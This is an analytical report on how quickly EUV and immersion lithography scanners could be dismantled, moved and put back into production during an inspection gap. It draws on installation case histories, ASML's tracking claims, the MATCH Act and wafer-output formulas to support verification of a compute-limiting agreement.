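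The scanner followed in March 2022, on four 747s and then more than 35 trucks. Intel doesn't appear to have published when the scanner left Oregon or when it printed its last wafer there. The flight takes less than a day, so the last pieces probably left Oregon in February or March. The dismantling must have started earlier, perhaps in January or February.

More than 100 ASML staff then worked on the installation, along with Intel engineers and outside contractors. Some of Intel's Irish staff had trained on the process in Oregon. The scanner produced its first light in December 2022, nine months after it arrived. About nine months after that, on 29 September 2023, Intel (2023) announced that the fab was in high-volume production.

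Much of the eighteen months between delivery and volume production had little to do with the scanner. Intel attributes the effort behind first light partly to qualifying the building's systems, which were all new. Hundreds of other tools then had to be ready before the scanner could be used to make a chip. Intel was also not in much of a hurry, because its Oregon fab already ran the same process. The case shows that a used EUV scanner can move 7,000 km and return to production, but it gives inspectors a poor idea of how fast this could happen.

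### Three months at Rapidus

The newest low-NA model went into a Japanese fab much faster. Rapidus (2024) announced on 18 December 2024 that ASML's machine had reached its Hokkaido plant, which was still under construction. Koike's slides give 25 December as the move-in date. According to TrendForce (2025), the first exposure followed on 1 April 2025, so the machine printed a pattern 14 weeks after move-in. In Ireland, it took nine months to reach first light, which is an earlier milestone.

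Rapidus's Koike told reporters that he didn't think anyone else had managed the installation in three months, and that "none of us slept" (Taipei Times, 2025). He was raising money at the time, so he had good reason to make it sound remarkable. But the dates are specific, and Rapidus was a new company installing the first EUV production machine in Japan. A team that had already installed ten would presumably be quicker.

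Rapidus started its first full batch of wafers on 16 June, 11 weeks after the first exposure. The wafers took just under 13 days to process, and on 10 July Rapidus measured working transistors on them, about six and a half months after moving the scanner in. Rapidus didn't disclose how many of the chips worked, and working transistors don't show that the fab is ready for volume production, which Rapidus plans for 2027.

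### The first High-NA machines

People usually quote ASML's figure of six months and 250 engineers for the first High-NA machine. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) reports that ASML first shipped modules to Intel in December 2023. ASML's spokesperson gave the six-month figure during a press tour in early 2024, when the machine could not have been in Oregon for anywhere near six months. The figure was therefore either a plan or a description of the machine at ASML's own site.

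By April 2024, about four months after its first High-NA scanner shipped, Intel had finished installing it and started calibration. Guru3D expected calibration to take several weeks to months. According to TrendForce, Intel installed its second High-NA scanner faster than the first, with the infrastructure already in place.

The dates for the production model, the EXE:5200B, are less certain. On 23 July 2025, van Gerven reported in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* that the first one had left the factory, almost certainly for Intel. But by 3 September the Korean memory maker SK Hynix had assembled one, which van Gerven (2025), in *SK Hynix installs high-NA EUV production tool*, calls the first assembled outside ASML, so the July shipment may have gone to Korea. Intel's acceptance test was complete by 16 December. Delivery and acceptance took about five months if Intel got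 the July machine, and less if it got a later one. That is fast for a 150-tonne machine of a new type, though Intel had already practised on two of the earlier model.

### An immersion scanner in 20 days

Measured installation times for immersion scanners are hard to find, and the best public figure is a design goal. Nikon's *LithoVision and SPIE Presentations Focus on Enabling 32 nm Production* (2010) lists a 20-day installation among the targets for its new immersion platform, along with an overlay of 2 nm and a speed of 200 wafers an hour. It reports test results for the overlay and the speed but not for the installation. Nikon later built a more modular machine, the NSR-S630D, partly to shorten the work at the customer's site, but doesn't say how much time this saves.

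ASML's immersion machines are similar in size and do the same job, so three to four weeks seems a fair guess for them too. Nikon also offers American customers help with move-outs, move-ins and pedestals for used scanners, according to its *Installation* page, and ASML has a similar relocation service.

### Scanners shaken by earthquakes

Recovery times after earthquakes give some idea of how long recalibration takes when a scanner isn't taken apart. On 3 April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake hit Taiwan, the strongest there in 25 years. TSMC told Fortune (2024) that it recovered 70% of its tools within ten hours and that its EUV scanners were unharmed. Newer fabs recovered 80% in the same time. All the tools were back by the end of the third day, according to Moomoo's summary of TSMC's stock-market filing.

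Industry insiders cited in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* (2024) said that lithography machines take longer to restore than other tools because the fab needs the supplier's equipment to calibrate them. A supply manager quoted by Taiwan News (2024) put the time at several hours to a few weeks, depending on the damage. Chen and Lin (2024) reported in *TSMC to recognize earthquake damage losses of NT$3 billion in 2Q24* that TSMC expected to lose about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance.

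Japan's earthquakes stopped chip plants for much longer. Renesas needed nearly three months to restart its Naka plant after the March 2011 disaster, and Sony needed about five weeks to restart its Kumamoto image-sensor plant after the April 2016 earthquakes. Both companies had damaged buildings to repair, so these times can't be treated as scanner recovery times.

The Taiwanese scanners stayed bolted together, sealed and connected throughout, and they recovered in days or, at worst, a few weeks. A scanner that a crew has taken apart would therefore take at least that long. The Taiwanese recovery also suggests that calibration alone need not take months when experienced people already know the machine.

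### Ordinary durations and fastest plausible ones

These companies were all working to commercial schedules. Some were installing the first machine of its kind and had to solve problems that later crews would not face. Others were waiting for a building or for the tools around the scanner. They also had to meet specifications that a covert fab could relax. A state could prepare the receiving building before the inspection gap began, buy spare parts in advance and work around the clock.

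In 2026 ASML took 22 weeks to build and test an EUV scanner and was aiming for 15 to 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Reassembling a relocated scanner should take much less time, because its modules are already built and have worked together before.

Rushing can shorten this work only so far, because water leaves vacuum surfaces slowly, temperatures take days to settle, and wafers have to pass through the fab before anyone can test the chips. A secret operation might also have fewer experienced people. The estimates below assume a skilled crew with the proper tools and procedures, a finished building and no serious damage in transit. They exclude the drive, which adds a day or two within one country.

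| Machine and step | Ordinary (estimate) | Fastest plausible (estimate) | Published figure (sourced) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Immersion DUV** | | | |
| Dismantling and crating | 1–2 weeks | 1 week | None |
| Crates to first exposure | 3–4 weeks | 2 weeks | 20 days for installation, as a design target (Nikon) |
| Calibration to acceptance level | 2–4 weeks | 1 week | None |
| Qualifying product layers | 4–8 weeks | 2 weeks | None |
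| Total | 10–18 weeks | 6 weeks | None |
| **Low-NA EUV** | | | |
| Dismantling and crating | 3–6 weeks | 3 weeks | None |
| Crates to first exposure | 14–26 weeks | 8 weeks | 14 weeks at Rapidus; 9 months to first light in Ireland |
| Calibration to acceptance level | 4–8 weeks | 3 weeks | None |
| Qualifying product layers | 8–16 weeks | 4 weeks | 9 months from first light to volume production in Ireland, in a new fab |
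| Total | 29–56 weeks | 18 weeks | About 18 months from arrival to volume production in Ireland |
| **High-NA EUV** | | | |
| Dismantling and crating | 4–8 weeks | 4 weeks | None |
| Crates to first exposure | 16–26 weeks | 12 weeks | About 4 months from shipment to the start of calibration in Oregon |
| Calibration to acceptance level | 4–12 weeks | 4 weeks | About 5 months or less from shipment to acceptance for Intel's EXE:5200B |
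| Total to acceptance | 24–46 weeks | 20 weeks | None |

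## Whether a scanner can be moved without its manufacturer

All of these estimates assume a skilled crew with the proper tools and procedures, all of which ASML usually supplies. If nobody else could provide them, ASML would know about every move, and an inspector could ask the company. Otherwise, a scanner might be moved without ASML knowing.

### What ASML supplies in a normal move

When ASML relocates a scanner, it plans and manages the move and sends experienced installation engineers, who follow its standard procedures. The service includes rental of the tooling and materials, and the customer can have the scanner refurbished or upgraded during the move.

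The rental of tools for moving a scanner is useful to an inspector. Renters have to return the tools, so most fabs probably don't own a full set. ASML also learns from a rental request that a scanner is about to move.

Relocation is a small part of ASML's support business. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, and *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) says more than 5,000 of its machines are in use. That is up to two employees per machine, though some must work in offices and training centres. ASML also stores spare parts near its customers and fills more than 99% of requests within 24 hours. An owner who secretly moved a scanner would either lose this support or have to order parts to the old address and carry them to the new one.

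According to ASML, a stopped machine can cost a fab thousands of euros per minute. At €1,000 a minute, a week's delay costs about €10 million. A commercial fab therefore has good reason to hire ASML even if its own crew could do the job but would take a week longer. So even if every commercial owner used ASML, that wouldn't show that a move requires ASML.

### Necessary, contractual or merely usual

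The table separates what a move physically requires from what ASML provides. The last column is a judgement, because ASML doesn't publish its procedures or contracts.

| Part of the move | Physically necessary? | Does it have to come from ASML? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan and order of work | Yes | No. People who took part in an installation could reconstruct much of it |
| Experienced crew | Yes | No, but nearly everyone with the experience has worked for ASML or beside its engineers |
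| Lifting and alignment tools | Yes | No. A good machine shop could copy them, given time and a set to measure |
| Service software and calibration routines | Yes | Probably, unless the owner already has access |
| Spare parts | Usually | Mostly, but an owner can stockpile them or strip another scanner |
| Warranty and later support | No | Yes, and a state can do without the warranty |
| Refurbishment or upgrade | No | No |

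Suppliers of complex machinery often void the warranty if somebody else moves the machine. This strongly deters a chipmaker that will need ASML's help again next year, but it would hardly stop a government that had decided to break a treaty.

Software is the hardest item to judge. ASML gives customers documentation and some of its software tools through a secure website, and trains their engineers in the Netherlands and Taiwan to troubleshoot and maintain the machines. It is unclear whether those tools are enough to rebuild a scanner from its modules. If one calibration routine needed a password that only ASML could issue, a crew might be unable to get the scanner past first light, even with perfect hardware.

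### The suspected EUV scanner in China

In 2026 ASML had to defend the claim that nobody can move its EUV scanners without it. In April, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders he was concerned that an EUV scanner might have reached China, where ASML has never been allowed to sell them. ASML responded with a document for US officials titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg made the exchange public on 19 June, citing people familiar with the talks.

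TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) summarises the document's claims that 314 EUV machines are in use, 26 are decommissioned, and none is in China. According to the document, ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and customers cannot remove, transport or relocate a machine without ASML because it needs specialised handling. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* adds that ASML told American officials it knew the exact location of all 340 machines.

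Anonymous senior US officials also alleged that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including special systems for transporting EUV machines, according to SoylentNews' *ASML denies it has ever shipped an EUV scanner to China*, a repost of a Tom's Hardware article. The officials declined to show evidence, citing its sensitivity, and did not claim to have proof that a complete machine was operating in China.

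ASML denied this as well, saying it had never sent China a "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Read literally, this might not cover transport equipment, which is used on a machine rather than in it. A lifting frame that fitted both EUV and DUV modules wouldn't be specially designed for EUV either. TechSpot reports a broader denial that covers all EUV-specific equipment, so the narrow wording may not be significant. Still, both sides could be sincere if some of the equipment fits both kinds of scanner.

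The Czech article *USA obvinily nejcennější firmu Evropy, že propašovala zakázaný stroj do Číny* (Volny.centrum.cz) lists ties to the Chinese company SwaySure among the officials' indications. The article gets the title of ASML's document wrong, so the SwaySure claim needs a better source before anyone relies on it.

The Dutch government stood by ASML. On the day of the Bloomberg report, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma called the export checks extremely robust and said the Dutch state was taking no action at that moment, according to ANP's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie*. On 2 July he told The Economist that the government was not currently investigating the claim, but would if there were anything to investigate.

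Outside opinion was mostly sceptical. Some industry observers ridiculed the rumour because of the machine's weight and the support it needs, Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*. The United States had aired such suspicions before without producing evidence, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. But people briefed on the new claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, while some thought that components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties.

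Another possible explanation is China's own EUV project. The Economist cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025 and were testing it in a Shenzhen laboratory. Intelligence about EUV equipment in China could refer to that prototype. This is speculation, but it would fit both the American suspicion and ASML's count.

No public evidence of an ASML EUV scanner in China seems to have appeared by early December 2026. By then, the argument between Washington and The Hague had moved on to DUV machines. It was unclear from the start what information would satisfy the Americans, as Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* noted in June.

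### How much ASML's answers would prove

ASML makes every EUV scanner on the market, so its production records should be complete. Outsiders can roughly check the total of 340 scanners against the sales ASML reports each year. They can't check the scanners' locations this way, and no outside body is known to have checked them.

An auditor could visit the fabs and read the serial numbers. A sample would be of little use if only one machine were missing. An auditor who checks n of the 314 working machines at random has a chance of

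$P = \frac{n}{314}$

of picking the missing one. Checking 100 machines gives 32%, and reaching 95% takes 299. The auditor would therefore have to see essentially all of them. This is feasible, since 314 machines spread over the 31 fabs that TechInsights counted would be about ten per fab.

The 26 decommissioned machines need a separate check. Their owners may have scrapped them, stored them or stripped them for parts. A machine that is switched off sends no data, so ASML's assurance depends entirely on its records. An auditor would want to see at least the projection optics of each machine, because they are the part that is hard to replace.

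ASML's claim about connections is plausible, and an alarm of this kind would be valuable. The crew has to unplug a scanner before taking it apart, and ASML would notice. But machines also lose their connections because of power cuts, network faults and maintenance. If each of the 314 machines did so once a month, ASML would get nearly 3,800 alarms a year. Most of these could be distinguished from a real move by how long the connection was lost. Even in the fastest case estimated earlier, a low-NA scanner would be out of use for about 11 weeks, from the start of dismantling to its first new exposure. An inspectorate could ignore interruptions of a day or two and ask about any that lasted two weeks.

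A lost connection shows that something has happened at the old address but doesn't show where the scanner is now. A live connection doesn't prove location either. The data reach ASML through the customer's network, so a scanner moved to the next building and reconnected to the same network might look like one just back from a long repair. An owner could also try leaving a computer in the old bay to imitate the data. How hard that would be depends on how ASML authenticates the data, which it has not published.

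A detected interruption helps inspectors only if ASML has to report it to them. Otherwise, ASML might not report it, for fear of losing customers.

The claim that customers cannot move an EUV scanner without ASML rests on specialised handling procedures, which people can learn. ASML's argument is much stronger as a claim about the scale of the work. Intel, one of its most experienced customers, still had more than 100 ASML staff on site to install a used EUV scanner in Ireland. An owner working without ASML would need a crew with comparable skills, copied tools and access to the software. This is physically possible, but no country outside ASML's supply chain is likely to have all three today.

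These assurances were also meant for a different threat. For an EUV scanner to have reached China, a chipmaker elsewhere would have had to lose one or give it up against its own interest. Under an agreement on AI chips, the owner itself might hide the scanner, with its government's help. The owner would control the building, the network and ASML's access to both. The scanner's size also offers less assurance here, because a load that would attract attention crossing an ocean might not on a 50 km drive.

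### Who else could move an immersion scanner

ASML's document covers only EUV machines. With immersion scanners, ASML is less likely to be indispensable.

The trade in used DUV machines is old and large. ASML buys back older systems, reconditions them in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States, and resells them. Powers puts the number of systems ASML handles this way at around 30 in a typical year. Of these, 20 to 25 are from the PAS family, which predates immersion, and only five to ten are newer. ASML had not refurbished any EUV systems by late 2023.

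That is a small share of the machines in use. If each of the 5,000 moved to a new building just once in 30 years, there would be about 170 moves a year. ASML's relocation service would handle some of the remaining 140. Dealers, rigging firms and the owners' engineers would presumably handle others, especially for old models whose buyers want to save money.

A used scanner on the market shows only that someone can remove it, and a crew from ASML may have done the work. The best evidence that the manufacturer isn't needed would be a documented case of an immersion scanner returning to production at a new site without the manufacturer's help. But a fab has little reason to publicise such a move, so a shortage of published cases would be only weak evidence that it can't be done.

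China is an unusually good place to find people who could move a scanner without its manufacturer. According to the CTS estimate, Chinese chipmakers imported about 180 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 2025. Most of these have probably been installed by now, so crews in China have done the same job on the same model perhaps a hundred times or more. Many of the installers must be ASML's local employees, with the chipmakers' engineers working beside them. They already know the order of the work and what usually goes wrong, and a state would need perhaps a few dozen of them.

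Former ASML employees have already used such knowledge elsewhere. Gore-Langton reports that a US court ruled in 2018 that a competitor founded by former staff had stolen company secrets, and other former employees built the Shenzhen prototype. Reassembling a scanner that was recently working is far easier than designing a new one. ASML told The Economist that it cannot control where former employees work, although confidentiality agreements bind them.

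Keeping the scanner running is harder than moving it. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but it doesn't give the basis for that estimate. If the estimate is about right, a hidden immersion scanner would remain useful for at least a year. It could run longer with stockpiled parts or parts from a second machine.

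A state with China's experience could probably move an immersion scanner without ASML. The scanner would very likely print again, though the first attempt might take a few weeks longer than ASML would need and the overlay might be worse.

### Machine tools that lock when moved

Japanese machine-tool builders have long faced a similar problem. A five-axis milling machine can make parts for cars or for uranium centrifuges, so Japan controls exports of the more capable models. A buyer could pass the checks and then ship the machine to someone who would not have passed. To prevent this, DMG Mori and other builders fit many of their machines with a relocation detector.

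The designs vary, but they generally work like this:

1. A motion sensor with its own battery stays on when the machine is unplugged.
2. If someone lifts, tilts or carries the machine, the sensor records it.
3. The next time the owner switches the machine on, its controller refuses to run.
4. The owner has to contact the builder and explain where the machine is and who will use it. The builder then supplies a release code or sends an engineer, or refuses if it suspects an illegal export.

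An earthquake, a knock from a forklift or a flat battery could trip one of these locks on a machine that hasn't moved, and the owner then loses production until the builder responds. A skilled owner might also defeat the lock by spoofing the sensor or by replacing the controller, as firms already do when they modernise old machine tools. Somebody with access to release codes might sell one.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because neither the builder nor the owner has much reason to publicize it. Japanese machine tools have turned up in Russian arms factories despite sanctions, but those cases are weak evidence of how well the locks work, because many of the machines reached Russia legally before the sanctions and not all had a detector.

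ASML doesn't appear to have described a relocation detector on its scanners. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Unlike a relocation detector, remote shutdown requires someone to decide to use it, and it presumably needs a connection, which the owner can cut.

In some ways a scanner would be easier to protect than a milling machine. A crew has to separate an EUV scanner's modules to move it, so the software could respond to that separation and ignore tremors. An immersion scanner's main body might travel nearly whole, so it would need a motion sensor as well. Replacing the controller would be much harder than on a milling machine. A scanner depends on ASML's software for the thousands of small corrections that give it nanometre accuracy, so a crew that bypassed the lock might still have a machine that printed badly.

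The main obstacle to relocation locks is political. A lock that stops a moved scanner could also stop one that is still in its declared fab. China would not want a Dutch company under American pressure to hold the release codes for its scanners, so an agreement might have to give them to an international inspectorate instead. Someone would also have to fit the locks to several hundred scanners already in Chinese fabs. ASML's engineers are the obvious choice, but the United States may soon restrict their access.

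Congress has so far paid more attention to tracking chips than to tracking chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A bill on chipmaking machines is moving through Congress with it but takes a very different approach.

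### The MATCH Act and the loss of a witness

That bill is the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Members of both parties introduced it in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It would press the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to match American export limits on chipmaking equipment for China. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain or depend on American technology.

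The published deadlines differ because the bill has a Senate and a House version. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the bill, the Senate version gives Washington 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90, while the House version sets 240 days. The Senate's maximum therefore equals the House's basic period, about eight months.

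The Senate bill's rules on servicing matter most for locating scanners. Zhang (2026) explains in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that repairs, software updates and other technical services for machines at designated Chinese facilities would need licences, which the government would normally refuse. Eastland reports that negotiators have since softened this, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not be banned outright. The effect of this change depends on how often the government grants permission.

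The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century. Sjoerdsma expected a vote in mid-December, according to Metronieuws' *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). He was still trying to get the Act removed from the defence bill, but the Dutch cabinet was also preparing for the Act to pass.

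The bill is meant to slow China's production of AI chips, and a servicing ban might well do that. But it would also remove ASML, the best-placed outside observer of China's immersion scanners. An ASML engineer who repairs a scanner sees which bay it is in and can read its serial number. Requests for parts show which machines are running, and a connected machine supplies data between visits. An owner would find it very hard to keep up a false story about a missing scanner through years of service calls, even though none of this amounts to an inspection.

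If servicing stopped, so would those observations. Chinese owners would also have good reason to disconnect their machines from ASML. A disconnected scanner would then no longer be suspicious, because several hundred would have been disconnected for the same innocent reason.

A ban would also help China learn to do without ASML. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times, quotes a lithography engineer who writes as Lithos Graphein. He expects the machines to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, the Chinese scanner maker, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and mine their data. IO+ reports a similar warning that chipmakers could dismantle, modify and copy their scanners. A company that regularly took scanners apart would gain nearly everything it needed to move one secretly, including a crew, tools and a plausible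 reason for having scanners in crates.

There is a reasonable argument for a ban, because it would make a relocated scanner harder to calibrate and repair, particularly in the first year or two, before Chinese firms had replaced ASML's parts and software. ASML is also an imperfect source of evidence, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China and usually has a duty to keep its customers' secrets. An inspectorate that relied on ASML would need a legal right to its records and some way to check them.

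Because the bill focuses on designated facilities, a scanner at a listed fab could lose its service while an identical one at an unlisted fab kept it. An owner would then have a commercial motive to move scanners between buildings, or to pretend to have moved them. Whoever applied the rule would have to know which building each scanner was in.

The softened version could help with this. If ASML needs permission for each service job, the United States could require it to report the serial number and location of every scanner it works on. Over time, these reports would produce a register of the restricted machines that still get service. The Netherlands might resist, since Sjoerdsma objects to American law governing Dutch companies. China might forbid the reporting, because under decrees it adopted in 2026, foreign firms face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.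 Customers could also decline ASML's help to keep their machines off the register, and those would be the machines an inspector most wanted to find.

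## How much could happen during an inspection gap

If nobody outside the state can say where a scanner is, inspectors can still work out what there was time to do with it. The calculation uses four lengths of time, in days:

- G is the length of the gap.
- a is the shortest time in which a crew could dismantle the scanner and get the last piece out of the building.
- b is the shortest time from then until the first exposure at the new site, including transport.
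- c is the shortest time from the first exposure to the first product wafer.

The inspection gap, G, starts when inspectors or their cameras last had the scanner in view. It ends when an inspector next examines it or finds it missing.

The end point of b is easy to misdate because press reports use "installed" loosely. TechPowerUp's *Intel Installs First EUV Tool in Irish Fab 34* (2022) reported in April that Intel had finished installing its scanner, but Intel (2022) did not announce first light until late December. An inspector who used the April report to date the end of b would have been more than eight months too early.

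### Three possible situations

If G is shorter than a, at least part of the scanner is still in its bay, and inspectors will find either a complete machine or one visibly in pieces. This assumes the scanner was whole when the gap began. If it was already open for maintenance, some of the disassembly was already done, so a should be shorter.

If G is longer than a but shorter than a + b + c, the scanner may be gone, but it has not yet printed a product wafer. Inspectors who find the bay empty then have some warning before it can:

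$W = a + b + c - G$

If G is longer than a + b + c, the scanner may already be printing. The number of wafers it can have printed, Q, is at most its daily output, w, times the days left over:

$Q \le w \, (G - a - b - c)$

Q counts wafers by the exposures they need. A wafer also has to pass through every other machine in the fab, which takes f days, so the number of finished wafers is lower:

$Q_{finished} \le w \, (G - a - b - c - f)$

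Where a bracket comes out negative, the answer is zero.

### Durations to put into the formulas

The first two rows below use the fastest plausible durations estimated earlier for each step, plus two days for the drive. Nobody seems to have published a time for a move to the next building, so the last two rows assume that a and b are roughly a third shorter, since the crew has less packing to do and needs no trucks. The value of c stays the same because a scanner that has been taken apart needs recalibrating even after a short move.

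| Move | a | b | c | a + b + c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-NA EUV, to another site | 21 | 58 | 49 | 128 days |
| Immersion DUV, to another site | 7 | 16 | 21 | 44 days |
| Low-NA EUV, to the next building | 14 | 42 | 49 | 105 days |
| Immersion DUV, to the next building | 5 | 10 | 21 | 36 days |

The shorter distance saves only about a fifth of the total.

### How many wafers a moved scanner could print

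The daily output is

$w = \frac{24 \, r \, u}{e}$

where r is the scanner's rated speed in wafers an hour, u the share of that speed it achieves over weeks of real use, and e the number of exposures each finished wafer needs on it.

Manufacturers publish rated speeds for their scanners. ASML (2015) rates the NXT:1980Di, an immersion model, at 275 wafers an hour. For low-NA EUV, *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* (van Gerven) gives more than 220 wafers an hour for the newest model and 160 for the one before it. These speeds hold only under standard conditions. Nikon, for example, rates its NSR-S625E at 280 wafers an hour when each wafer needs 96 shots, each exposing one small field. A chip design that fits the field badly needs more shots per wafer, so the scanner processes fewer wafers an hour.

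The share of its rated speed that a scanner achieves in practice is harder to determine. ASML (2010) reported that the fastest scanner so far had processed a million wafers in 37 weeks, an average of about 3,900 a day including downtime. At an assumed 70% of its rated speed, an NXT:1980Di would process about 4,600 a day. That rate is plausible for a newer machine in a well-run fab but probably an overestimate for a hidden one.

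| Quantity | Low-NA EUV | Immersion DUV | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated speed, r | 220 an hour | 275 an hour | Sourced (van Gerven; ASML) |
| Share achieved, u | 70% | 70% | Assumption |
| Exposures per wafer, e | 20 | 40 | Assumption |
| Daily output, w | 185 wafers | 115 wafers | Calculated |
| Time in the fab, f | 50 days | 50 days | Sourced (Koike's figure for priority wafers in a conventional fab) |

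The exposures per wafer are the weakest numbers here. The assumed ratio of two immersion exposures to one EUV exposure is the low end of the range in Korea JoongAng Daily, which is two to four or more DUV cycles per EUV exposure. At four to one, e for the immersion scanner would be 80 and its output would halve.

The formulas also assume that the receiving fab has enough etching and deposition equipment to keep up, and that production starts at full speed on the first day. Neither is likely, so the results are upper limits.

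### Two weeks, two months and nine months

Counting two months as 60 days and nine months as 270, the worst that could have happened by the end of each gap is:

| Move | Two weeks | Two months | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-NA EUV, to another site | Partly dismantled, still in its bay | Gone; two-thirds of the way through transport and reassembly | 142 days of printing, up to 26,000 wafers |
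| Immersion DUV, to another site | Gone; in transit or being reassembled | 16 days of printing, up to 1,800 wafers | 226 days of printing, up to 26,000 wafers |
| Low-NA EUV, to the next building | Last pieces just leaving | In the new building, in its first days of calibration | 165 days of printing, up to 30,000 wafers |
| Immersion DUV, to the next building | Nearly reassembled | 24 days of printing, up to 2,800 wafers | 234 days of printing, up to 27,000 wafers |

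After a two-week gap, EUV scanners would still be at least partly in their bays unless they were only being moved to the next building, but an immersion scanner could be gone. If inspectors noticed its absence immediately, they would have about 30 days before it could print its first product wafer at another site, and about 80 days before it could finish one. The warning helps only if somebody can find the scanner or put pressure on the state within that time.

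The two types of scanner differ most clearly over a two-month inspection gap. An EUV scanner could have been removed from the fab but couldn't have printed anything for sale or use. An immersion scanner could have been printing product for 16 to 24 days, but no wafer would be finished, because each one needs 50 days.

After nine months, a scanner moved in any of the four ways could have produced finished wafers. With the 50 days subtracted, the total is about 17,000 wafers for an EUV scanner moved to another site, 20,000 for an immersion scanner moved to another site, and 21,000 for either type moved next door.

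CTS's estimate for the NXT:1980i is a rough check on the assumptions above, which give an immersion scanner 42,000 wafers a year. CTS estimates that one scanner can make more than 100,000 AI chips a year, which would mean only two or three good chips from each of those wafers. A wafer has room for dozens, so either CTS's estimate is very conservative or a real Chinese scanner finishes far fewer than 42,000 wafers a year. At CTS's rate, 226 days of printing would give about 62,000 chips.

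At CTS's rate of about 270 chips a day, one day of printing could exceed the draft treaty's 16-H100 threshold. The disagreement therefore matters less than it seems to for an agreement that strict, because inspectors need to know whether printing could have started at all more than how fast it went.

### Why not just use the scanner where it stands?

A state that wanted to print as many wafers as possible during the gap would leave the scanner in its declared fab. An immersion scanner that stays there loses no time to dismantling or calibration, so it could print up to 31,000 wafers in nine months, compared with 26,000 after a move. Over two months the difference is proportionally much larger, with 6,900 wafers if the scanner stays and 1,800 if it moves. An EUV scanner could print 50,000 wafers in nine months without moving, nearly twice as many as after a move to another site.

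Moving the scanner helps the state only after the inspectors return, when they would be able to observe the machine if it were still in the declared fab. If the scanner stayed hidden for three years, it could print over 120,000 wafers on the same assumptions. The gap matters mainly because it gives the state an opportunity to remove the machine, since the wafers printed during the gap would be a small part of the harm.

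### Taken away, used and brought back

An empty bay gives the move away, so a state might try to return the scanner before the inspectors do. The crew then has to dismantle, transport and reassemble it twice. It also has to qualify the scanner for product at the hidden site, and afterwards recalibrate it well enough to pass a test in the declared fab. If that last step takes c₀ days, the minimum time for the round trip, before any production, is

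$R = 2(a + b) + c + c_0$

The state doesn't have to requalify product layers in the declared fab, so c₀ can be shorter than c. We assume c₀ covers only calibration to acceptance level, which takes at least one week for an immersion scanner and three weeks for an EUV scanner, by earlier estimates.

| Move | Round trip with no production | Days of printing in a nine-month gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-NA EUV, another site | 228 days | 42 |
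| Immersion DUV, another site | 74 days | 196 |
| Low-NA EUV, next building | 182 days | 88 |
| Immersion DUV, next building | 58 days | 212 |

None of these trips fits into two weeks. In two months, only an immersion scanner next door could go and return, leaving two days for printing. In nine months, the EUV scanner from another site could print for 42 days, which isn't enough to finish a single wafer unless other scanners completed the remaining layers.

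The value of c₀ depends on how the inspectors check the scanner. If they only look at it from a walkway, the crew can skip calibration and could even bring back a convincing shell instead of the scanner. If they ask for a printed test wafer, the crew needs the full calibration time.

A state would also have little reason to move a scanner away and back during the gap, because it could print more wafers by leaving the scanner in place, for the reasons just given. A round trip might make sense if inspectors were still monitoring something else that would reveal extra production at the declared fab, such as its electricity use or the trucks leaving it. A state might also take a scanner away to copy it, which would require no production time.

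### If the durations are half as long

The fastest durations have little direct evidence behind them. Suppose a, b and c are all half as long, while the scanner's speed and the 50 days in the fab stay the same:

| Move | a + b + c | Two weeks | Two months | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-NA EUV, another site | 64 days | Gone | Gone; 4 days short of printing product | 206 days, up to 38,000 wafers |
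| Immersion DUV, another site | 22 days | Gone; being calibrated | 38 days, up to 4,400 wafers | 248 days, up to 29,000 wafers |
| Low-NA EUV, next building | 52.5 days | Gone; being reassembled | 7.5 days, up to 1,400 wafers | 217.5 days, up to 40,000 wafers |
| Immersion DUV, next building | 18 days | 4 days short of printing product | 42 days, up to 4,900 wafers | 252 days, up to 29,000 wafers |

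The nine-month results for immersion scanners hardly change, because the move already took up only a small part of the gap. The EUV results rise by around 30–45%. A two-week gap no longer guarantees that an EUV scanner is still in its bay, and a two-month gap is about long enough to move one and start production. With c₀ halved too, an immersion scanner could make the round trip to another site in 37 days, leaving 23 days for printing in a two-month gap.

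Even then, no wafer could be finished within two months. That conclusion assumes a wafer takes 50 days to make, but Koike claims 15 days for priority wafers at Rapidus. A fab that fast could finish wafers from an immersion scanner in a two-month gap. Even at the original durations for another site, it would have about a day to do so.

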